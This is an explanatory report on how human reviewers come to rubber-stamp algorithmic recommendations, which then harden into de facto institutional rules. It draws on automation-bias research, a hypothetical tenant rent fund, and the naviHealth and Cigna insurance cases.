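# How AI Recommendation Defaults Harden into Institutional Policy

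## What it means for a recommendation to become a rule

Courts, hospitals, banks and government offices use computer models to advise on decisions. The model estimates a risk or recommends a course of action, and a person with the authority to disagree makes the final decision. Lawyers and engineers call this keeping a "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that more than forty US government policies require human oversight or involvement of this sort. They also argue that adding a person does not by itself fix an algorithm's faults, because the combined system has problems of its own. One such problem, which this report calls hardening, develops slowly. People follow the recommendation so regularly, and the institution arranges so much of its work around their doing so, that the recommendation comes to work as a rule, though nobody with the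 power to make rules ever adopted it.

A hypothetical city runs a small fund that lends money to tenants who are behind on their rent. It buys a model that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and prints "lend" or "refuse" at the top of the file, but a clerk makes the decision. In the first week, the clerk reads every file before looking at the suggestion, and disagrees with about one in eight suggestions. Some of these disagreements are well founded, such as when a tenant has a new job that the records don't show yet. Others come only from the clerk's sympathy for families with small children.

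By the sixth month the clerk looks at the suggestion first, because there are sixty files a day and the suggestion has usually been right, as far as anyone can tell. In the second year a software update starts pre-filling the suggested outcome. To choose a different outcome, the clerk has to type a reason and wait for a supervisor, and disagreements drop to one in fifty. In the third year the clerk leaves, and the replacement learns the job from a two-page guide that lists this step as "confirm outcome", although the ordinance that set up the fund still gives the decision to an officer. The office now plans its staffing on three minutes a file. The vendor retrains the model on the fund's own loans, which include almost no one the model had marked for refusal.

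### Score, recommendation, default and decision

A score is only a prediction, such as a 58 percent chance that an applicant will repay a loan. A recommendation attaches an action to the score, such as refusing everyone below 60 percent. Someone chose that cutoff, and could have chosen 50 percent with the same model and data. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calls this a normative mapping from predictions to actions. Whoever sets the cutoff is judging whether it is worse to refuse someone who would repay or to approve someone who would not.

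A default is what happens if nobody objects. A recommendation default is the course that takes effect, or needs the least effort, when a person accepts what the model suggests. At the rent fund, the decision is whether the tenant gets a loan or a letter. The fund acquired a strong default in its second year, when the software began filling in the answer.

Albright places institutions on a spectrum from no algorithmic information, through predictions alone and predictions with recommendations, to binding rules that dictate the outcome. A recommendation hardens into a rule when an office moves towards the binding end while the recommendation formally remains advice. Courts have begun to consider how institutions use such outputs, not just their formal status. The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision where the lender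 "draws strongly" on it.

A recommendation may not affect the decision of someone who already has the score. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing cases on either side of a cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Applicants who score 59 and 60 are nearly alike, but one file is marked "refuse" and the other "lend". If lending jumps between those two scores and barely changes between 58 and 59, the recommendation is the likely cause. The method measures the effect only for cases near the cutoff, and it can't separate that effect from the effects of anything else that changes at the same score. Albright faced the second problem in Kentucky's bail courts, where the risk label shown to judges switched from "moderate" to "high" at the same score where the recommendation of lenient bail stopped. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright measured the gap in lenient bail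 at that score before and after the state introduced recommendations, and took the difference. After a further correction for judges who had previously ignored the labels, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cutoff.

People tend to stay with whatever option is already selected, partly to save effort and partly because they take it as a recommendation. Psychologists call this the default effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts a study of organ donation in which 82 percent of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, 42 percent when not donating was the default, and 79 percent when nothing was preselected. The neutral group made it possible to see that almost all of the difference came from the default against donating. A pooled analysis of 58 default studies, summarised by Columbia Business School,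 found that people with two options chose the preselected one about 27 percent more often on average. Recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. Organ donors are also choosing for themselves, and a clerk who chooses for a stranger may well behave differently.

### Four signs of hardening

An outsider could look for four signs that a recommendation had become a rule at the rent fund: the fund accepts nearly 100 percent of the model's recommendations, its acceptance no longer depends on whether the model is right, it keeps following a recommendation after it is withdrawn or follows it blindly when it changes, and it writes the recommendation into policy. Each sign can appear without a rule, so none is conclusive alone.

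Acceptance is the easiest to observe. An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of all recommendations that people override. Most case-handling software records enough to calculate it. At the rent fund it fell from about 12 percent to 2 percent. A low rate may mean that the clerk defers to the model, but it may also mean that the model is good, that the files are easy, or that the clerk reached the same answers alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) separates a person's "active decision", the one they would make without a recommendation, from their compliance, which is whether they adopt a recommendation when they get one. When the clerk's own judgement matches the model's, the record is the same whether the clerk ignores the recommendation or obeys it.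 The recommendation can change the decision only where the two would have differed, and a log of final decisions does not identify those cases.

Frequent overrides don't prove that people are taking care, either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

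How often people override a model matters less than whether they override its mistakes. The error-catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people override. A clerk who overrides 2 percent of all files might be catching every error the model makes, or none. Where acceptance has hardened into a rule, people accept wrong recommendations as readily as right ones. They can even do worse on the wrong ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Accepting recommendations without a check that could have led to rejection is commonly called rubber-stamping. It can have causes other than laziness. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Wagner and colleagues on reviewers "not having the time, context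 or skills" to decide properly. Even careful reviewers can have a low error-catch rate, because some errors can't be detected from the file alone.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or without looking for other evidence. It is one reason people miss errors they could have caught. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, and acting on advice that is wrong. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It is hard to measure because a person who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a method from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues, which counts only cases where someone first judged correctly and then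 switched to match the system's wrong output. This method requires a record of the first judgement, which the rent fund never kept. A clerk who sees that a recommendation is wrong but signs it to avoid a conversation with the supervisor is not showing automation bias, although the tenant gets the same letter.

If the city switches the model off and the clerks go on refusing the same kinds of tenant, the advice has become an organisational routine, a repeated pattern of work that staff follow without deciding on it afresh. If instead the vendor moves the line from 60 to 70 and refusals rise to match within a week, with no questions from anyone, the fund's lending policy is whatever number is in the settings. Either way, nobody is weighing the individual case. Albright cites a possible real instance of the second response, in which release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement halved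 after its risk tool stopped recommending release, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Both responses could also have innocent explanations. The clerks may have learned something true from the model, or the new line may be better and they can see why.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a trial that could help to distinguish skill loss from learning. It compares people who had an algorithmic tool and then lost it with people who never had it. If the first group now makes worse decisions, its skill has eroded, whereas better decisions mean it learned something from the tool.

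Codification means writing the recommended course into a target, policy, contract or software setting. It is the easiest sign to prove because it leaves documents behind. But staff ignore many written policies, so a document alone doesn't show that a recommendation works as a rule. Codification can also be ordinary rulemaking, as when a city council debates a cutoff in public and votes for it, and tenants can find and challenge the result. It is worrying in cases like the rent fund, where the rule sits in a preselected box and a staffing formula that nobody thought of as policy.

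Regulators have been moving towards tests that combine more than one kind of evidence. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, even if a person is formally assigned to it. This approach seems right. If reviewers accept nearly every recommendation and catch few errors, it is already hard to argue that a person decides. If their decisions also shift with every change in the system's settings, that claim has little support.

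### The stages, and where they can stop

At the rent fund, the recommendation hardened into a rule in five stages. First, the clerk kept agreeing with the model, mostly for good reason, and agreeing became the normal way to finish a file. Then the clerk checked less, because reading a file feels like a waste of time when the answer is nearly always the same.

Disagreeing with a recommendation then became riskier. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), an earlier paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, models how a recommendation can change what people want as well as what they believe. Someone who privately thinks a recommendation is wrong still has a reason to follow it if departing from it may trigger an audit or a backlash. Albright interprets the Kentucky results similarly, suggesting that when a judge follows a recommendation and the case turns out badly,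 some of the blame goes to whoever wrote the recommendation.

The preselected box, the guide and the three-minute file codified the recommendation. Finally, the data began to confirm the rule, because refused tenants never had the chance to repay and the fund's records held very few cases that could show a refusal was wrong. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) makes the same observation about bail and bank loans, where a mistake becomes visible only if the bail or loan is granted. These stages can occur in a different order. When a manager sets a target for agreement with the recommendations on the first day, codification comes first and the habits follow.

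Any of the stages can stall or reverse. If the local paper reported an embarrassing refusal, the clerks might go back to reading files, or the supervisor might tire of the sign-offs and drop them. The council could rewrite the guide. The fund could lend to a few randomly chosen tenants it would otherwise have refused, and find that most repay.

Wang and Baiocchi give the early stages a simple mathematical form. In slightly simplified notation, the chance that a person agrees with a recommendation is

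p = q + a + bS

where q is how often the person would agree without seeing it, a is the immediate effect of seeing it, and S is a running average of past exposure that climbs from 0 towards 1. The coefficient b gives the direction of the drift. For automation bias, b is positive and agreement rises whether or not the model is right. For alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing many that did not matter, S grows only when the model errs and b is negative, so people drift away from it. In the third version, calibrated reliance, experience raises agreement with right recommendations and lowers agreement with wrong ones.

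Automation bias and calibrated reliance can produce similar rates of agreement with the model. For example, if q is 0.80, a is 0.05, b is 0.10 and the model is right nine times in ten, agreement settles near 95 percent under automation bias and near 93 percent under calibrated reliance. But the clerk with automation bias catches only 5 percent of the model's errors, while the clerk with calibrated reliance catches 25 percent.

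There is little direct evidence on which path people take. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes over repeated use. The limited evidence from courts points away from hardening. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and decision aids, found no sign of over-reliance and cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which automated recommendations became less influential over time.

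## Why reviewers check less after many correct recommendations

The clerk at the rent fund began checking less before anyone changed the software or wrote a guide. Reading a file takes minutes that the clerk could spend on the next one, and when the model is good, most readings end in agreement. Each agreement lowers the clerk's estimate of the model's error rate, so the next reading seems less worth the time. Eventually the clerk stops reading files, so the clerk finds no errors, however many there are, and has no reason to start again.

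*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes this as a self-amplifying loop of rising trust and falling effort. It also describes an opposing loop, in which noticing an error lowers trust and leads people to check more again. Which loop dominates depends heavily on how often people notice errors.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A new reviewer has no idea how often a model errs and treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the reviewer then checks n recommendations and finds nothing wrong, Bayes' rule puts the estimated error rate at

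1 / (n + 2)

The reviewer's estimated error rate is 50 percent before the first check, 10 percent after eight clean checks and 1 percent after 98. Suppose an uncaught error is 100 times as bad as having to do one check. Checking is then worthwhile as long as the estimated error rate is above 1 in 100. After 98 clean checks the estimate is exactly 1 in 100, so checking and not checking are equally good. After the 99th it falls to 1 in 101, and the reviewer stops checking.

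If the model's true error rate is 2 percent, the reviewer should keep checking, because the average harm from an unchecked recommendation is equivalent to the effort of two checks. But the chance that 99 recommendations in a row are all correct is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14 percent, so roughly one reviewer in seven will see no errors and stop. Over the next 1,000 files, each of these reviewers skips 1,000 checks and lets through about 20 errors, which do harm equivalent to the effort of 2,000 checks.

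Finding an error only delays the point at which a reviewer stops checking. With k errors in n checks, the estimated error rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so each error found keeps the reviewer checking for another 100 files. Some reviewers still see a long enough run of clean files later, and about 20 percent of all reviewers eventually stop. Reviewers also miss errors. If a check catches only three errors in four, it is still worth doing, but 22 percent of reviewers now see 99 apparently clean files in a row. The problem is worse for a reviewer who counts every file that drew no complaint as correct, because the estimate keeps falling after the checks end.

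If the true error rate is half a percent, about 61 percent of reviewers would correctly stop checking after 99 files, but their records at that point would look exactly like those of the unlucky 14 percent. The example also treats checking as all or nothing, which makes stopping too early look harder to correct than it has to be. With a 2 percent error rate, a reviewer who kept reading one file in twenty would find an error about once every thousand files, which would usually be enough to push the estimate back above 1 percent.

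A better model can lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who sees a model's signal about a candidate and can also spend effort, C, to examine the application and get the answer right. The recruiter examines it only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter carefully reads the application of a candidate with a 70 percent chance of being good and makes the right decision. The recruiter hires a candidate with a 93 percent chance on the signal alone, and 7 in 100 such hires are mistakes. Improving the model leaves fewer candidates in the range the recruiter examines, so joint accuracy can fall as the model improves, and it recovers only as the model approaches perfection. For the recruiter, the effort saved is worth more than the errors, though the employer or the candidate may disagree.

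### Does checking really decline?

Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. The applications used data from an OECD skills survey that had measured each person's mathematical ability, so the recruiters' choices could be scored for accuracy. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had a perfect algorithm, a good one or a weaker one, and Dell'Acqua told them which. Compared with recruiters who had a better algorithm, those with the weaker one spent longer on the résumés, were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically, and chose more accurately. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. This is good evidence that people put in less effort when they believe a system is accurate. But these recruiters believed it because they had been told, so the experiment is weak evidence about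 whether a run of correct recommendations produces the same belief.

Reichenbach and colleagues tried to test that link directly and found much less effect than the theory predicts. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Before accepting a diagnosis, students could open the readings needed to check it. Half saw five correct diagnoses before a wrong one, and the other half saw 20. Six of the 44 students in the first group accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did 5 of 44 in the second. If trust built up steadily, the second group should have accepted it more often. Among students who worked the full two hours, trust ratings rose at first if the aid had not yet failed, but checking did not decline significantly.

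A single early failure made a much bigger difference. The aid had given half the students in each group a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of those 44 students, 2 followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail.

The missing decline is a problem for the theory but may not refute it. After 20 clean checks, the reviewer in the worked example still puts the error rate at 1 in 22 and would go on checking. The experimenters had also warned the students to verify every diagnosis, a warning few offices give with any force. The effect of the early failure fits the example better, since one discovered error roughly doubles the estimated error rate. But people may become more careful only about the kind of failure they have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants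 experience alarms that failed to sound. Those participants became more careful about the alarms but not about the system's diagnoses.

Reviewers can also check as often as before but less attentively. Of the 11 students in the life-support experiment who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of the five seem not to have taken in what was on the screen. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) calls this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of which files a reviewer opened would look the same as if the reviewer had checked them carefully.

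A study of radiologists comes closer to showing the effect of a short run of good advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. On those twelve, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 percent even among very experienced ones. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, so the comparison can't show how much those suggestions contributed, since the radiologists might have deferred to the product from the first image.

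### Whether people notice when a system gets worse

The corrective loop works only if people notice errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had set its advice themselves. It was right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, then 60 percent, then 50 percent, and for none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

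The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Since there were only two possible answers and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, participants still rejected 58 percent of the wrong recommendations. In the first block, they rejected enough good advice to do worse than the system alone. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

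Half the participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. In the last block, they caught 52 percent of the AI's errors, while those who saw its answer first caught 65 percent. The researchers had expected committing first to help, and it is a popular safeguard because a person who has already formed a view should be harder to sway. These participants' initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, and from the second block onwards were more accurate than their final ones. On balance, then, they were abandoning correct judgements for wrong ones, which is automation bias even by the strict definition that requires a correct first judgement.

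Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants blamed themselves for the disagreements. Their confidence in their own first answers dropped before their trust in the AI did, even though those answers had not got worse. In terms of the worked example, a reviewer who finds a conflict and concludes "I must have misheard" records a clean check, so the visible error does not change the estimate.

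The trial is better evidence about noticing failure than about growing complacent. Ten recordings are too few to build much of a habit, and the participants' initial trust probably came more from the advertised 96 percent than from experience. The blocks also always came in the same order, and the last one combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

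Giving reviewers feedback on their performance may not be enough to keep them checking. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants received immediate feedback on their performance with an automated aid. Their trust depended on how reliable the aid was at the start and did not adjust when its reliability changed.

Reviewers also sometimes check a recommendation but have no way to see the error. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment with 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, who predicted how American high-school students had scored on a maths test. They used a nine-item profile that included family background, favourite subject and career plans. Each participant received a recommended score from either a statistical model or another person, and 184 of them could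 change it before submitting. The recommended score was already filled in, so it was easy to accept, yet these participants changed 63 percent of the recommendations.

Participants who could adjust the recommendations changed the least accurate ones less often, and by less, than the others. They adjusted 60 percent of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentile points, and 64 percent of the rest. When they did adjust a recommendation, they moved it by an average of 9.6 points if it was in the least accurate quarter and 11.3 points if it was not. Their final predictions were slightly less accurate than those of participants who could not change the recommendations.

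A likely explanation is that participants had only the student's profile, which was also all the model used, so both would overestimate a student with a promising profile and a terrible score. Deference to machines is less likely, because participants changed advice from the model about as often as advice from a person, though they changed the model's advice by slightly less. Participants received no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether checking rises or falls with experience.

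### Reviewers who did catch the errors

The best counterevidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers on its child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether a call needs investigation. The software labeled calls above a certain risk "mandatory," and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close those cases. The county later discovered that some of the displayed scores were wrong because a glitch had been feeding incorrect inputs into the model. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

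The workers did take the tool into account. After its launch, investigation rates for calls that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58 to 71 percent. But the workers did not follow the label blindly, investigating 66 percent of all calls that carried it and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underrated families the workers had sent on, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range, so the workers seem to have been picking up real danger.

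The study is more persuasive than most laboratory work because it observed experienced people making serious decisions. But it doesn't show that human review is reliable, because workers still accepted more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels. Some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't cover. A label counted as mistaken if it differed from what the model should have displayed, and the model itself could have been wrong.

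People can also turn against a system altogether. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still predicts better than a person would. This reaction is much stronger than the updating in the worked example, where one error leads to another hundred checks rather than dismissal of the model. In the classic experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, as Sele and Chugunova summarise them, people who had seen no feedback on the algorithm's performance either preferred its advice or were indifferent. This helps to reconcile aversion with the opposite finding in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), whose six experiments found that people without special expertise gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice from a person. People may rely too much on an algorithm until they see it fail,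 then drop it too quickly. An office could plausibly make that switch after a single embarrassing case.

Both patterns depend on people responding to how accurate a system seems. They may respond instead to whether they like what it recommends. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more willing to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Researchers call this selective adherence. It could badly distort the learning process, because a reviewer who accepts recommendations without checking them when they match a prejudice never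 finds out how many are wrong.

### Why the results differ

The Allegheny workers and the Zurich students probably differed most in what they could see. The Allegheny workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which still had the correct information even when the score had used faulty inputs, so their evidence was partly independent of the model's mistake. The Zurich students had only the profile. An institution that gives its reviewers a summary generated from the model's inputs puts them in much the same position as the students, however conscientious they are.

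Independent evidence isn't enough to stop reviewers from deferring to the AI. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay every recording as often as they liked and still deferred. Confidence in one's own judgement seems to matter too. The Allegheny workers had screened calls without a score before the tool arrived, while nearly half of the heart-sound participants reported no professional experience. On average, the heart-sound participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts as middling. The researchers found that experience made no difference to the results, but with 48 participants they could easily have missed a modest effect.

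De-Arteaga and colleagues also point to the kind of task. Most research on automation bias comes from cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle discover the relevant fact now. Most research on algorithm aversion comes from forecasts of what people will do later, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong and people can easily hold the machine's mistakes against it. This tendency is not a firm rule, since participants in the Zurich experiment preferred the algorithm on a prediction task.

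The evidence that workload reduces checking is clearer. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, concludes that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. The effect appears in both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. A clerk with sixty files a day has more demands on their attention than a volunteer in a quiet laboratory, so experiments may understate the problem in busy offices.

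The largest gap in this evidence is the short time it covers. The laboratory sessions lasted a few hours at most, and the Allegheny data stop at the end of 2017, about 17 months after the launch. The workers' good record may also have depended on learning the job before the score existed, whereas the rent fund's replacement clerk had never decided a case without a suggestion on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

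## How organisations turn agreement into targets, settings and written rules

The rent fund's first clerk had a habit of accepting the model's suggestions. When that clerk left, the replacement picked up the habit within days from a two-page guide, a preselected box and a schedule that allowed three minutes a file. Following the model had become the normal way to do the job, although no instruction required it.

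### Routines as described and as performed

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argue in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm stores much of its knowledge in what its people regularly do. A skill that nobody uses tends to fade, even if a manual describes it. On this view, the rent fund began to lose its ability to assess tenants without a score when its clerks stopped doing so, regardless of what the ordinance required.

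Nelson and Winter also describe a routine as a truce. Managers and staff want different things from a job and can't renegotiate every task, so they settle on a way of working that both can accept, and they are wary of anything that might upset it. At the fund, the clerk gets through sixty files without trouble and the supervisor has few exceptions to sign. A new clerk who overrode one file in eight would upset that arrangement even if every override were right. The tenants have no part in the truce, although they suffer most of the harm from its mistakes.

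Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland's *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003) distinguishes between a routine as people describe it (the ostensive aspect) and as they perform it (the performative aspect). Everyone in a company can explain that hiring means attracting, screening and choosing applicants, but no two hirings go exactly the same way. Descriptions can also differ between people. A council member would say that an officer decides each loan, while the clerk would say that the job is to confirm the outcome. Feldman and Pentland's later work separates both aspects from artefacts such as forms, handbooks and software, which may match neither.

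People use the description of their work to guide and justify what they do, and what they do gradually changes the description. A recommendation can therefore become a rule without anyone adopting it. For example, clerks confirm so many suggestions that they start to call the step "confirming", and eventually someone writes that word in the guide.

Feldman and Pentland concluded that routines can produce change as well as stability, because every performance can differ a little from the last. But that requires people to have some freedom to vary what they do. If an office makes every override difficult, staff will make fewer of them, and the office will have fewer chances to learn that a different decision would have worked.

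### How a routine absorbs a recommendation

Offices often make it slower to disagree with a model than to agree, though they seldom forbid disagreement. The rent fund did this by requiring typed reasons and a supervisor's sign-off for overrides. Asking for reasons is sensible, because some overrides are careless or prejudiced, and a record of them can reveal the model's faults. But an office that wanted to know whether its clerks were thinking would also ask them to explain some of their agreements.

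Staffing then makes the new pace hard to reverse. Suppose each override takes an extra 12 minutes. If the clerk handles sixty files a day and overrides one in fifty, that is about 1.2 overrides, which add 14 minutes. At the original rate of one in eight, the clerk would make 7.5 overrides, adding 90 minutes. If the city has set the day's budget at three minutes a file, or 180 minutes, returning to the old rate would exceed it by about 40 percent. The clerk would have to work late or skimp on other files, and the overrides would appear to be the problem when measured against the budget.

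Managers can also measure how often staff deviate from the model and judge them by it. They can count agreements every day, but they may wait a year to learn whether a loan was a mistake, and they never learn whether a refusal was. A manager who wants consistent decisions will naturally use the agreement count. If staff have to explain every deviation but none of their agreements, the model's prediction has become a target they are expected to match.

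Finally, someone may turn the recommended course into a target, a software setting or a written rule. A software setting is especially easy to overlook as a source of policy because it takes effect whether or not anyone reads it.

### NaviHealth's length-of-stay target

The US company naviHealth manages care after hospital treatment for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the federal government's health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of those insurers, bought it in 2020. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier patients in its database and estimates how long the patient will need nursing home care. The company's case managers gathered patients' records, ran the software and recommended either more care or an end to payment. A company physician made the final decision.

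In a series for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) used internal documents and interviews with former employees to show how the company managed those recommendations. In 2022 it set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days the software projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days.

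A group target makes some sense, because if the projections are right on average, long and short stays should roughly cancel out. But they do so reliably only across a large number of patients. One case manager had 27 patients, and the software had given one of them 17 days. If it had given all 27 the same, the total would have been 459 days. The 3 percent target would then allow almost 14 extra days across the whole group, and the 1 percent target fewer than five. A single patient who needed another week because of pneumonia would be enough to exceed the 1 percent target.

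Suppose also that actual stays vary around a correct average with a standard deviation of 8 days, a figure chosen only for illustration. The total for 27 patients then has a standard deviation of 8 × √27, or about 42 days, far more than the allowance. A case manager who made every decision correctly would miss the 1 percent target about 46 percent of the time and the 3 percent target about 37 percent of the time. Even over a year, with about 580 patients, the case manager would miss the 1 percent target by chance about 30 percent of the time.

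A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 percent figure was based on company-wide data, where it would make much more statistical sense. But Ross and Herman found it in one case manager's performance goals and in a presentation that tracked a group of case managers against it each month.

The 2023 target also included "short stays", in which patients chose to recover at home or quickly returned to hospital. If these counted at their actual length, a patient projected to stay 17 days who went back to hospital after three would leave the case manager 14 extra days for other patients, just as if the patient had recovered that quickly.

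The target was one of several pressures on staff to keep to the projected date. Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers questioned requests to extend care and suggested retraining for people who made them repeatedly. The formal safeguard was against denials, which only a physician could issue, but staff had to defend extensions. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 in one recent week and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. After complaints in 2021 that one physician kept overturning recommendations for more care, a supervisor told staff that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of this complaint and that it trained its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

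A NaviHealth training document told case managers how to reply to nurses who thought a patient was unsafe to discharge. They were to explain that the projection already compared the patient with similar people, and the document included the question, "Why would this patient be any different?" There could be many reasons, since an average shows little about how much patients vary. But the script put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to depart from the projection. NaviHealth said it intended the document to draw out evidence for a longer stay, not to set an absolute rule.

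UnitedHealth rejected the broader account. It said medical directors used Medicare's criteria to make adverse decisions, staff were not rewarded for using the tool to deny care, and their performance was judged on many factors. The documents are strong evidence that the targets existed, but the evidence of how managers enforced them depends more on former employees, most of them anonymous. Amber Lynch, a former case manager who spoke openly, said naviHealth dismissed her for missing performance goals, including one for length of stay, but also for filing paperwork late.

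It is less clear how much the targets changed patients' stays. The case managers in the presentation met the 1 percent target early in 2023 but exceeded it in the summer, so it did not fully control their decisions. Some adherence to the projections also predated the targets. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the software estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days. Her insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or use the bathroom alone. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Former employees say they had more discretion before the takeover, so the targets may have tightened a practice that already existed in some places.

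The company could also loosen its rules quickly. NaviHealth had separate written restrictions that stopped frontline reviewers from approving nursing-home rehabilitation for certain groups, including most people who already lived in nursing homes. Reviewers had to send those requests to a physician. Current and former employees said the physicians nearly always refused. The company disputed this, but also said it did not know its denial rates. In November 2023, managers abruptly told reviewers to use more of their own judgement. The change came shortly before federal audits were due to start, and the company attributed it to an internal review.

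### Cigna's list

The insurer Cigna wrote its rule before its doctors had any habit of agreeing with the software. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a company system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). Cigna listed tests and treatments, along with the conditions for which it would pay for each. Software picked out claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

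At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly seventy doctors full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

Some of the savings depended on skipping a proper review of each claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. At the time, it paid for every such test without looking at the file. The company estimated that listing the test would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 a denial, and it added the test. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. By those figures, Cigna would have lost money if a nurse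 and a doctor had considered each claim properly.

The company also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months. Unlike naviHealth's target, these scorecards measured volume rather than deviation from the software's recommendations, but a doctor working at that pace had little time to reach a different decision.

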